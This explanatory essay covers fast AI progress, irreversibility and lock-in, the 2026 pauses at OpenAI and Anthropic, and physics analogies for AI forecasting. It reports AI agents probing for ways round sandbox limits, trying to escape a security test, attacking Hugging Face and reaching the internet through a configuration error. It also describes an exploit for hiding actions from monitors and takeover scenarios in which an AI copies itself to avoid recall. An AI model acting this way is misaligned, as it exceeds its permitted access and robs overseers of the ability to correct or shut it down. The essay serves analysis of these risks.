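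Faster AI progress is a problem only if the response to it doesn't speed up as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if every process in society accelerated equally, the same history would take less time. But people don't think faster when technology advances faster. A tenfold acceleration would be like living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

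AI can speed up some of the response, for example by monitoring other AI systems around the clock. It may help less with decisions that require many people to agree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down. They argue that the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Once AI systems can do as much research as all human researchers together, total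 research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has. They think AI will probably reach this point within two decades and could reach it much sooner.

They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. To allow for slow physical experiments, they raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting bigger and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

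This leaves a margin of a thousand, so their conclusion could hold despite large errors in the growth rates. The allowance for experiments is less secure, because they assume it rather than derive it. If a drug trial takes five years, a million extra researchers may not make it much shorter. They answer that slow fields don't hold back the average, and that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply much of the progress. This defends the estimate well but weakens the link to irreversible danger, because a century of progress in mathematics and software alone would not produce large numbers of new weapons and factories.

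### How a development could become permanent

A developer can recall a badly behaved AI model, as a carmaker recalls a faulty car, provided that it controls every copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a system with the wrong goals could prevent this. It might behave well until it is released, and by the time anyone discovers the problem, it might have copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. The prediction is that recall stops working once copies are running on computers that people can't find or switch off. Whether any system would try this, and how an escaped copy would get enough computing power, remain open questions. OpenAI could still act against the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

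People could also use AI to make their own power permanent. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. A ruler with a loyal automated army would no longer depend on them, and could use AI to search surveillance records for dissenters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger may come earlier than a takeover by AI systems, because AI can more easily help people who already have power than seize power from everyone. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance if the same group controlled it. The forecast is that refusal will become a weaker check on rulers, but it doesn't cover which country or group would be involved, or whether rivals with their own AI would keep that group in check.

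*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how human influence could decline until people can no longer take it back, even without a hostile AI or a would-be dictator. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reasons to serve people even when nobody forces them to. If AI systems do the work, those reasons weaken. Each handover may look sensible because the AI is cheaper or better, and an organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition might drive the handover whether or not it made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how fast human influence would decline, and it is also uncertain whether voters would use their remaining influence to stop it.

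The hardest part of responding to a loss of reversibility is noticing it, because there may never be an obvious moment of alarm. The software company that He and colleagues studied already relies on AI for most of its code. If it gave up AI and went back to its output of early 2025, it would make about two-thirds fewer changes. That would be a large loss, but it would be possible because the company's developers can presumably still write code. Going back would be much harder if those developers left and their successors had never learned to write code themselves.

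Some people might also hand over control on purpose. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi uses "handoverism" to mean planning to let AI systems take charge. He reports that the AI safety researcher Jan Leike rejects the idea, but thezvi fears that the companies have no better plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. A deliberate handover would be easy to notice, but no easier to reverse than an unintended one.

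*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or perhaps much longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its decision-makers, regularly compare the ones in use with those copies, and replace any that had changed.

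This could work because most of the copies are unlikely to be corrupted at once. Suppose that each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and that the institution follows the majority. With five copies, the chance that most are corrupted at the same check is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If all the copies shared a mistake from the beginning, following the majority would preserve it.

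Finnveden and colleagues claim that such a lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen, and they don't predict which values would last or who would choose them. If it did happen, the far future might be easier to predict than the decades before it, because the institution would prevent most of the changes that normally make long-range forecasts fail. This is nearly the reverse of Vinge's opaque wall. The period of rapid change would be hard to foresee, but the world after it might hardly change in the respects that the institution controls.

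### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think we can't leave all these problems for a superintelligence to solve, even if it has the right goals, so there is more to work on now than its goals. They list a wide range of "grand challenges", developments whose handling could change how well the future goes, and sort them by whether help from superintelligence would come in time.

| When to prepare | Challenges | Reason |
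|---|---|---|
| Now | AI takeover, highly destructive weapons, concentration of power, damage to public reasoning | They could arrive before superintelligence can help. |
| Now | Lock-in of values, competitive pressure to cut corners, the rights of digital minds, ownership of space | Some chances to influence them will disappear early. |
| Mostly later | Nanotechnology, technology that reshapes people's preferences | They will probably arrive late, when much better help is available. |

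Concentration of power belongs in both of the first two rows. For example, neither the United States nor China yet knows which of them would build superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one-in-five chance of getting them all, so both have a reason to promise to share. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, even if AI drafts them in seconds.

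By contrast, if someone searches for new drugs by hand today, AI may soon do most of the same work much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to nanotechnology, but they still want a few people to develop expertise in it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* admits that its list of challenges is incomplete. If the discoveries of the past century had all arrived between 1925 and 1935, even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the resulting problems. The paper therefore emphasizes preparations that would help with almost any challenge, such as training officials to use AI advice. It also suggests agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would help people decide faster, and it doesn't require knowing which emergency is coming.

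### Could slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about the deadline. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around the motors. Similarly, a new AI model may arrive suddenly, but companies still have to build products with it, and customers have to reorganise their work. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow this down further.

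If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will see many small failures before a large one and have time to respond. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over drastic measures aimed at one predicted catastrophe. They also expect people to control AI through audits, monitoring and limits on access, even if its goals are imperfect.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals often don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. A doctor, for example, can consult a chatbot long before the hospital adopts one. This weakens the comparison with electric motors, which no worker could install alone, but the doctor's use is still reversible because the doctor can stop consulting the chatbot.

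A bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can use a model for research before the public adopts it. The July attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal evaluation, and much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came from the company's own use of AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would not have delayed either. Slow adoption is also a poor defence against gradual disempowerment, which happens through adoption. People would have longer to object, but they may see less reason to do so because no single step is alarming.

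The two sides have since narrowed their dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that strong artificial general intelligence developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree about how soon such systems are likely to arrive.

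### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted or delayed some of their most advanced work. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how quickly an AI company can correct course.

One of them looks much like the trial and error that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely, but this one often looked for ways around them. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, improved its tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. The company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since, according to IT Brief UK.

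The response to the Hugging Face attack was slower. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended, but Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that the agents had started trying to escape in May, so OpenAI took at least seven weeks to notice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that once the company knew, it immediately paused work in its research clusters with advanced models that could run code or use tools with internet access. Some of this work soon resumed under tighter controls.

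OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It started that run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

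OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. That hour starts only when the monitor detects something, whereas most of the seven weeks passed before anyone had noticed anything, so the new target is little help with behaviour that the monitor misses.

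A month after OpenAI announced these measures, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet, which the company says it fixed. The August measures had therefore left serious gaps, although OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to get out without its monitors detecting them.

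Outside groups also found gaps. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

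These cases show that a company can stop its own systems quickly once it knows about a problem. They don't test the harder version of the race, because OpenAI could still switch off everything it needed to and didn't need a rival or a government to agree.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that did not follow an incident. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic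 took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks this is slightly too low. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay is also partly meant to protect the AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and better protection against theft makes an irreversible loss less likely even if AI progress doesn't slow at all.

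Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If the rule covered every improvement, at most 26 generations of AI could follow one another in a year. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most four to six a year. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months.

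Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

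Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, since he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Both positions have to deal with competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses alone for longer than that may gain time to correct its own models, but it can't stop a less careful rival from building something that nobody can undo. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants compulsory rules because he thinks a single company that ignores them could endanger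 the public.

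## What the physics comparisons show

The boundary of a black hole is an exact example of a point of no return, because nothing that crosses it can get back out. Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes, and other writers have compared an intelligence explosion to melting ice, the weather and a nuclear reactor. These comparisons make abstract claims easier to follow, but they can make a forecast about AI seem as well founded as physics. To judge whether that is justified, we need to know why physicists can predict some things and not others, and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

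### Black holes

A mass M that doesn't spin becomes a black hole if it all fits inside a sphere of radius

$$R = 2GM/c^2$$

where G measures the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, R is about 3 kilometres. The surface of this sphere is the event horizon. Light from inside can't get out, so outside observers can't see in. At the centre, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts infinite curvature, and this is the singularity.

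People who compare AI to a black hole often confuse the horizon with the singularity, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complained in *What is a singularity?* (2014). One of her examples is the claim that we can't see beyond the technological singularity, just as we can't see beyond a black hole's event horizon. The laws of physics work normally at the horizon. A traveller who crosses it can see what is inside but can never return to tell anyone, so people outside have no observations of the interior. The theory fails at the singularity, where paths through space and time end and nobody can calculate what comes next.

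Vinge used the image of a black hole's centre in 1983 and of an event horizon in 2008. In his 1998 replies, he explained the metaphor as the failure of a smooth, simple model, and added that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he wanted to convey. He thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggests something becomes infinite, and he liked another participant's alternative, "the transcendence", although it has religious overtones.

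A smooth model can fail without anything becoming infinite. Hossenfelder gives the example of $e^{-1/x}$, which has what mathematicians call an essential singularity at x = 0. Suppose a quantity stays at zero until x = 0 and then follows this function. At x = 0, its value, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on are all exactly zero, so someone extrapolating from perfect measurements up to that point would expect it to stay at zero forever. But it rises to 0.00005 at x = 0.1, 0.14 at x = 0.5 and 0.37 at x = 1. Hossenfelder thinks von Neumann may have meant this kind of failure, because Ulam's paraphrase contains the words "essential singularity". That is possible, but "essential" may have its ordinary meaning there.

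Hossenfelder asks what the singularities of mathematics and physics have to do with the technological one, and answers, "Nothing, really." She sees no reason to believe that the laws of physics, or predictability in general, will break down in the next few decades. But she concedes that prediction may become impossible in practice, because predicting what an AI will do might require something more powerful than that AI. This is much of what Vinge claimed, since he never said that physics would break down. She told a commenter that she objects to the word "singularity" more than to the idea.

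Physicists usually treat a singularity as a sign that they have pushed a theory too far. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) gives the example of an early model of the atom in which electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the Sun. According to the physics of the time, the electrons would radiate energy and, in far less than a second, crash into the nucleus, where the force on them would become infinite. Since atoms don't collapse, physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut thinks predictions of a technological singularity are equally wrong, and that a singularity is only ever a hint that new knowledge is close.

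Hut's argument applies well to von Foerster's population curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It applies less well to his own example, Moore's law, because an exponential curve is finite at every date. The effect of removing an infinity also varies. Quantum theory replaced a collapsing atom with a stable one, so the old model had the outcome wrong. Physicists widely expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove the singularity from black holes too, but, as Hossenfelder notes, they would still be black holes. A traveller who fell in still couldn't leave. If a growth model for AI predicts infinity, it must fail somewhere, but we can't tell from this whether it fails early, like the model of the atom, or only after AI has become too powerful for people to control.

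In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity. He argued that seeing past the horizon is difficult, but that we can still infer what it is like inside. In the *Epilogue* to his 2005 book, he wrote that we draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, and that we can think about the world after the singularity in the same way.

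Kurzweil's black hole comparison is a good reply to anyone who assumes that we can't know what we can't observe. But physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have tested general relativity outside it, and nothing in the theory suggests that the laws change at the horizon. Kurzweil reasons from curves of computing power, and Vinge disputed that those curves would still hold once machines do the engineering. For the comparison to work, Kurzweil needs a theory that holds both before and after that change. The laws of physics do, but they tell us much less about the future than he claims his curves do.

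The event horizon is a better comparison for irreversibility. A traveller can cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing, and find out only when trying to leave. People could hand over control to AI systems in the same way, through steps that each seem harmless. But physicists can calculate where a horizon lies from the black hole's mass, and nobody has an equivalent formula for AI.

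### Melting ice

Yudkowsky and Soares use melting ice to explain how an outcome can be predictable when the path to it is not. If you drop an ice cube into a glass of hot water, you can't calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but you know that the cube will melt. They call this prediction "near-certain" in a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. That wording is correct, because the reverse is physically possible. The University of Pittsburgh's *Ice* (2008) recounts how the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann imagined that the molecules of a puddle could by coincidence separate into an ice cube and warmer water. *Entropy Explained, With Sheep* points out that if you filmed a single molecule as ice melts and ran the film backwards, its motion would still obey the laws of physics.

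We never see a puddle freeze in a warm room because of the number of molecules. Consider a gas in a box, where each molecule is equally likely to be in the left half or the right. With 10 molecules, the chance that all of them are on the left is 1 in 1,024. With 100, it is about 1 in $10^{30}$. The share on the left typically differs from one half by about

$$1/(2\sqrt{N})$$

where N is the number of molecules. For 100 molecules that is one-twentieth, but for $10^{24}$, roughly the number in a few large ice cubes, it is half a trillionth. Temperature is predictable for the same reason, because it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, as Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2022) explains.

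The prediction holds only if there are many molecules, they keep colliding and mixing so that no arrangement is especially likely, and nobody is sorting them. If they moved in step, the average over $10^{24}$ molecules would be no more reliable than the value for a single one.

The many goals an AI system might have, most of them bad for us, could play the role of the molecules. But this comparison has the same weakness as the power-seeking theorems, because developers don't choose among the possible goals at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges objects that similar reasoning would imply that a phone's autocorrect can't work. There are too many possible corrections to check at each keypress, but autocorrect does much better than chance because it doesn't check them all. Physicists have good evidence that collisions mix molecules thoroughly, but nobody has shown that training does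 the same to goals.

When they turn to AI, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on steering rather than averaging. On their book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* applies the reasoning about Deep Blue to a newer chess program, Stockfish, and to superintelligence. Stockfish wins because it adjusts to whatever its opponent does, whereas water molecules don't steer toward melting anything.

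Steering can even undo the prediction that the ice will melt. *Entropy and Temperature* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if you knew the state of every molecule in a glass of hot water, you could, leaving quantum effects aside, extract electricity from it and leave an ice cube behind. In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, he writes that the energy of the water's molecules counts as heat because we don't know the water's exact state. So we can count on the ice to melt only as long as nobody can exploit the details we average over. A superintelligence is worrying largely because it might exploit details we overlook, which makes it more like the person who knows every molecule than like the water.

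We can also predict less about the outcome from a mind's skill at steering than from the heat of water. Ice melts in every glass of hot water. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the same website, explains that two minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but two minds that are very good at steering may steer toward different outcomes. To forecast extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument that training would make AI steer toward the wrong outcome.

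Quirk accepts much of the book's case but objects that the ice cube comparison implies the confidence of a natural law. The book itself contains a counterexample. When flight attendant Vesna Vulović's plane crashed in 1972, anyone would have confidently predicted her death, but she survived. Forecasts about a single case, such as one person in a crash or the first superintelligence, can go wrong in ways that forecasts about $10^{24}$ molecules can't.

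Averages do play a role inside AI systems. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the physicist Dan Roberts compares a neural network to a gas. We can explain why the pressure of a gas rises with temperature without following each molecule, because simple laws emerge when there are very many molecules. Roberts argues that the same approach suits large networks, and that we can use it to study how their behaviour changes with size. This supports forecasts of a network's overall properties, but it doesn't yet let us calculate what goals the network will have.

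### Weather and pinball

The physics of chaos supports a different claim, that some forecasts are impossible for anyone, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ grows to $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size Δ, it lasts for

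$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day, so λ is about 0.69 per day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100 times its original size. The forecast then lasts 6.6 days. Instruments ten times as precise add ln(10)/λ, or 3.3 days. Doubling the original 6.6 days requires instruments 100 times as precise as the original ones, and tripling it requires instruments 10,000 times as precise.

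Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that beyond about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than the historical average for that place and season. They add that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, and guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power is being applied to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

The formula may even overestimate how far ahead a forecast can reach. It assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In a turbulent fluid, small whirls change faster than large ones, so a forecaster who measures finer detail gains less time with each improvement. If each improvement adds half as much time as the one before, the total can never pass a fixed limit. Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that fluids seem to have such a limit, however small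 the initial error.

A superintelligence could build better instruments, but the same formula would apply, and quantum physics would stop it from reducing δ to zero. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to illustrate how much room this leaves to improve on human ability. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Computers play chess much better than people do. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, because tiny differences in the ball's path grow with every bounce.

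AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan the chain of events in a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, because at some point the chain would run into something chaotic. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener speak to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This sets off events that no human could follow, until somebody builds the factories the AI needs to kill everyone.

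AI Impacts also suspects that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. Where a brain is chaotic, errors typically grow within less than a second, so even a nearly perfect copy would soon behave differently from the original. A superintelligence then couldn't test arguments on a copy of you and choose the one that works. But persuasion seldom requires such precision. A swindler can know that an offer of easy money will tempt some people without predicting a victim's exact words. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is clearly predictable. In a reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter calls it crazy to expect anyone to forecast a person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead.

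A stronger objection is that an agent can control things it can't forecast. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a LessWrong post, analyses a ball's path over 12 bounces and concludes that chaos limits how skilled any player can be. Commenters replied that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. As the post acknowledges, these players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it. One commenter cited tokamaks, nuclear fusion machines whose plasma would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't keep correcting it.

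The weather example shows why this works. If errors double every day, nobody can forecast next month's weather. But someone who could measure the error once a day and push it back to its original size would keep it from ever more than doubling. Fast corrections can make up for poor prediction, and so can strong ones. AI Impacts grants that people might be controllable even if unpredictable, if the controller's inputs arrive faster than the errors grow.

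Chaos is therefore a good argument against an AI that acts once and relies on a long chain of consequences, but a weak one against an AI that watches the results and keeps intervening. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly concludes that prediction has real limits, but that they don't seem to meaningfully restrict what AI could do. We should still be sceptical of claims that AI has overcome chaos. The commenter on pinball says neural networks are good at predicting chaotic systems, but *How chaotic is chaos?* warns that some papers making this kind of claim overstate their accuracy.

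The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more modest argument from the same limits. They think intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction still works, and cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over the long term. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because intelligence still helps somewhat in chaotic systems and people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic. Chief executives may also need charm more than doctors do, which would explain the Swedish data without invoking chaos.

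The formula applies to human forecasters too. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler describes the book's hard calls as essentially chaotic, because small changes in the world could drastically change the answers. The statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable. We can't forecast the weather in Paris for a particular day next July, but we know that July will probably be warmer than January. We know this from records of many past years, and nobody has a record of past intelligence explosions. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, in which case even a long record may be misleading.

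### Chain reactions

A nuclear reactor resembles Good's loop more closely than the weather does. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splits that each split causes, so one split leads, on average, to $k^n$ splits n generations later. If 1,000 nuclei split in the first generation, the reaction will have died out after 10,000 generations if k is 0.999, but will have grown to about 22 million splits per generation if k is 1.001.

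The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that each improvement in AI triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so k is above 1. If k and the generation time were constant, growth would be exponential, which corresponds to r = 1 in the growth equation. A runaway reactor is therefore dangerous even without a finite-time singularity.

Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists can tell how close such a pile is to running away before it does. While k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source starts a chain that dies out, and the average number of neutrons in the whole chain is

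$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = 1/(1-k)$$

If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces k new ones on average, and k is below 1, a single neutron starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, including the first. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Physicists can work out k by counting neutrons as they add uranium, then estimate how much more uranium would bring k to 1. The method is reliable because a neutron in the ten-thousandth generation splits uranium about as readily as one in the first, so measurements below the threshold also predict well what happens just above it.

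AI research lacks this constancy. Each generation of AI has different abilities from the last and works on whatever problems earlier researchers failed to solve. Yudkowsky had to estimate the returns from indirect evidence, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. He proposed that people on each side state their assumptions as curves of returns on investment, so that others could check which curves the historical record rules out. This would make the dispute clearer, but it is a poor substitute for measuring k. Yudkowsky was also still looking for a theory like the one nuclear physicists had for what happens when k passes 1.

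In a passage that Quirk quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to compare superintelligence to a reactor. They write that both involve forces that may amplify themselves too fast for people to react. In a reactor like Fermi's, most neutrons cause the next split within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, and each split caused an average of 1.001 more (k = 1.001), the power would nearly triple every second. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons emerge only after a delay, often of several seconds. The reaction needs these late neutrons to keep growing, so the same increase takes about a minute and operators have time to respond. If k rises above about 1.0065, the fast neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the delay no longer gives operators that time.

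AI research also has slow steps, such as building chip factories, which limit the pace as long as the loop can't keep growing without them. If better software alone could sustain the growth, slow factories would protect people no more than late neutrons do in a reactor above 1.0065. This is a good reason to measure how much of AI progress comes from software. But unlike reactor engineers, who know where their threshold lies and can keep well below it, AI developers could cross theirs without knowing.

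### The largest possible computer

Limits on computation are easier to apply to AI, because AI systems run on physical machines. Roberts asks how large a computer can get before it collapses into a black hole. The mass of a pile of N identical servers grows in proportion to N, and so does the radius of the event horizon for that mass. The radius of the pile grows only as $N^{1/3}$, so the event horizon eventually overtakes it. Roberts estimates that this happens at about $10^{37}$ GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

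At the size and weight he gives for a server, such a computer would weigh more than 100 million Suns, and its radius would be nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly $10^4$ GPUs. If the number of chips in the largest AI computer doubled every year from there, it would reach the limit in about 110 years.

Other limits would apply much sooner. Roberts calculates that a million servers with eight GPUs each would need as much power as New York City at its summer peak. Signals also take longer to cross a larger computer, because they can't travel faster than light. He concludes that the cycle of AI systems designing better AI systems must eventually stop. But he thinks this matters in practice only to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, and probably not to those who think of it as a technology, even a transformative one.

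This is one researcher's opinion, published on the site of a firm that invests in AI companies. He uses it to argue that we should weigh AI's harms and benefits as we would for other revolutionary technologies. The black hole calculation doesn't depend on his opinion, and it rules out infinite computing power but not a superintelligence. In his epilogue, Kurzweil also accepts finite limits. He estimates that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform $10^{42}$ calculations per second, ten thousand trillion times as many as all human brains combined. Even if that estimate is a trillion times too high, the computer would still perform ten thousand times as many calculations per second as all human brains.

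### When a comparison supports a forecast

A physical comparison supports a forecast about AI only if the mechanism that makes the physical system predictable is also present in AI. Bostrom's track hypothesis is a good test case because he borrowed the word "attractor" from the study of physical systems, where it means a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because the sides slope that way and friction uses up its energy.

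Bostrom's comparison to a marble rolling in a bowl works only if something plays the part of the slope and the friction. A superintelligence could do both by pushing events towards the state it prefers and correcting whatever knocked them off course. But if its goal changed or rivals interfered, the state events were heading towards would change before they reached it.

Even a fixed surface may have several hollows, and then where the marble comes to rest depends on where it starts. If it starts near the ridge between two hollows, a slight push decides which one it rolls into. In Bostrom's hypothesis, the values of the first superintelligence are that push, and we can't predict those values from the comparison.

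A forecast that fails this test may still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about human extinction even though the comparison to a melting ice cube gives us no reason to expect it.

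## From naming a failure to giving its probability

Someone who warns about an AI failure may be making one of three claims. For example, the warning might be that an AI system could copy itself onto computers nobody can find, so that its developer can't recall it.

- *A claim of possibility* is that this could happen.
- *A conditional claim* is that it will probably happen if stated conditions hold, for example if the system prefers not to be recalled, behaves well until its release, and can break into other computers.
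- *A claim of probability* is that it will happen with a definite chance, such as 5 percent by 2035.

To get from the conditional claim to a probability, we need to know how likely the conditions are. If F is the failure and C stands for the conditions, then

$$P(F) = P(F|C)\,P(C) + P(F|\text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)$$

Suppose the escape is 80 percent likely if the conditions hold and 1 percent likely if they don't. If the conditions have a 5 percent chance, the total risk is about 5 percent. If they have a 50 percent chance, it is about 40 percent. So even if everyone accepts the argument for the 80 percent figure, the total risk could still be anywhere from 1 to 80 percent, depending on how likely the conditions are.

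People often mistake an argument that an AI could escape for evidence that it is likely to. A story about the escape, with a stolen password and rented servers in Iceland, can make listeners more worried because they can now easily imagine it, even though each added detail makes that particular story less likely. The opposite mistake, also common, is to treat the lack of an established probability as proof that the danger isn't real.

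### Are failures easier to predict than successes?

People who think we can foresee failures but not successes often argue that a good future requires many things to go right, and that one mistake may be enough to ruin it. If ten independent things each have a 90 percent chance of going right, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. We could then expect at least one to go wrong without knowing which.

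In one sense, though, failure can't be easier to predict than success. If failure means that people can no longer correct AI systems, and success means that they still can, then anyone who gives failure a 10 percent chance also gives success a 90 percent chance. Failures seem easier to predict largely because we describe them more broadly. "Loss of control" covers a vast number of futures, whereas people who describe a good future usually have a fairly specific one in mind.

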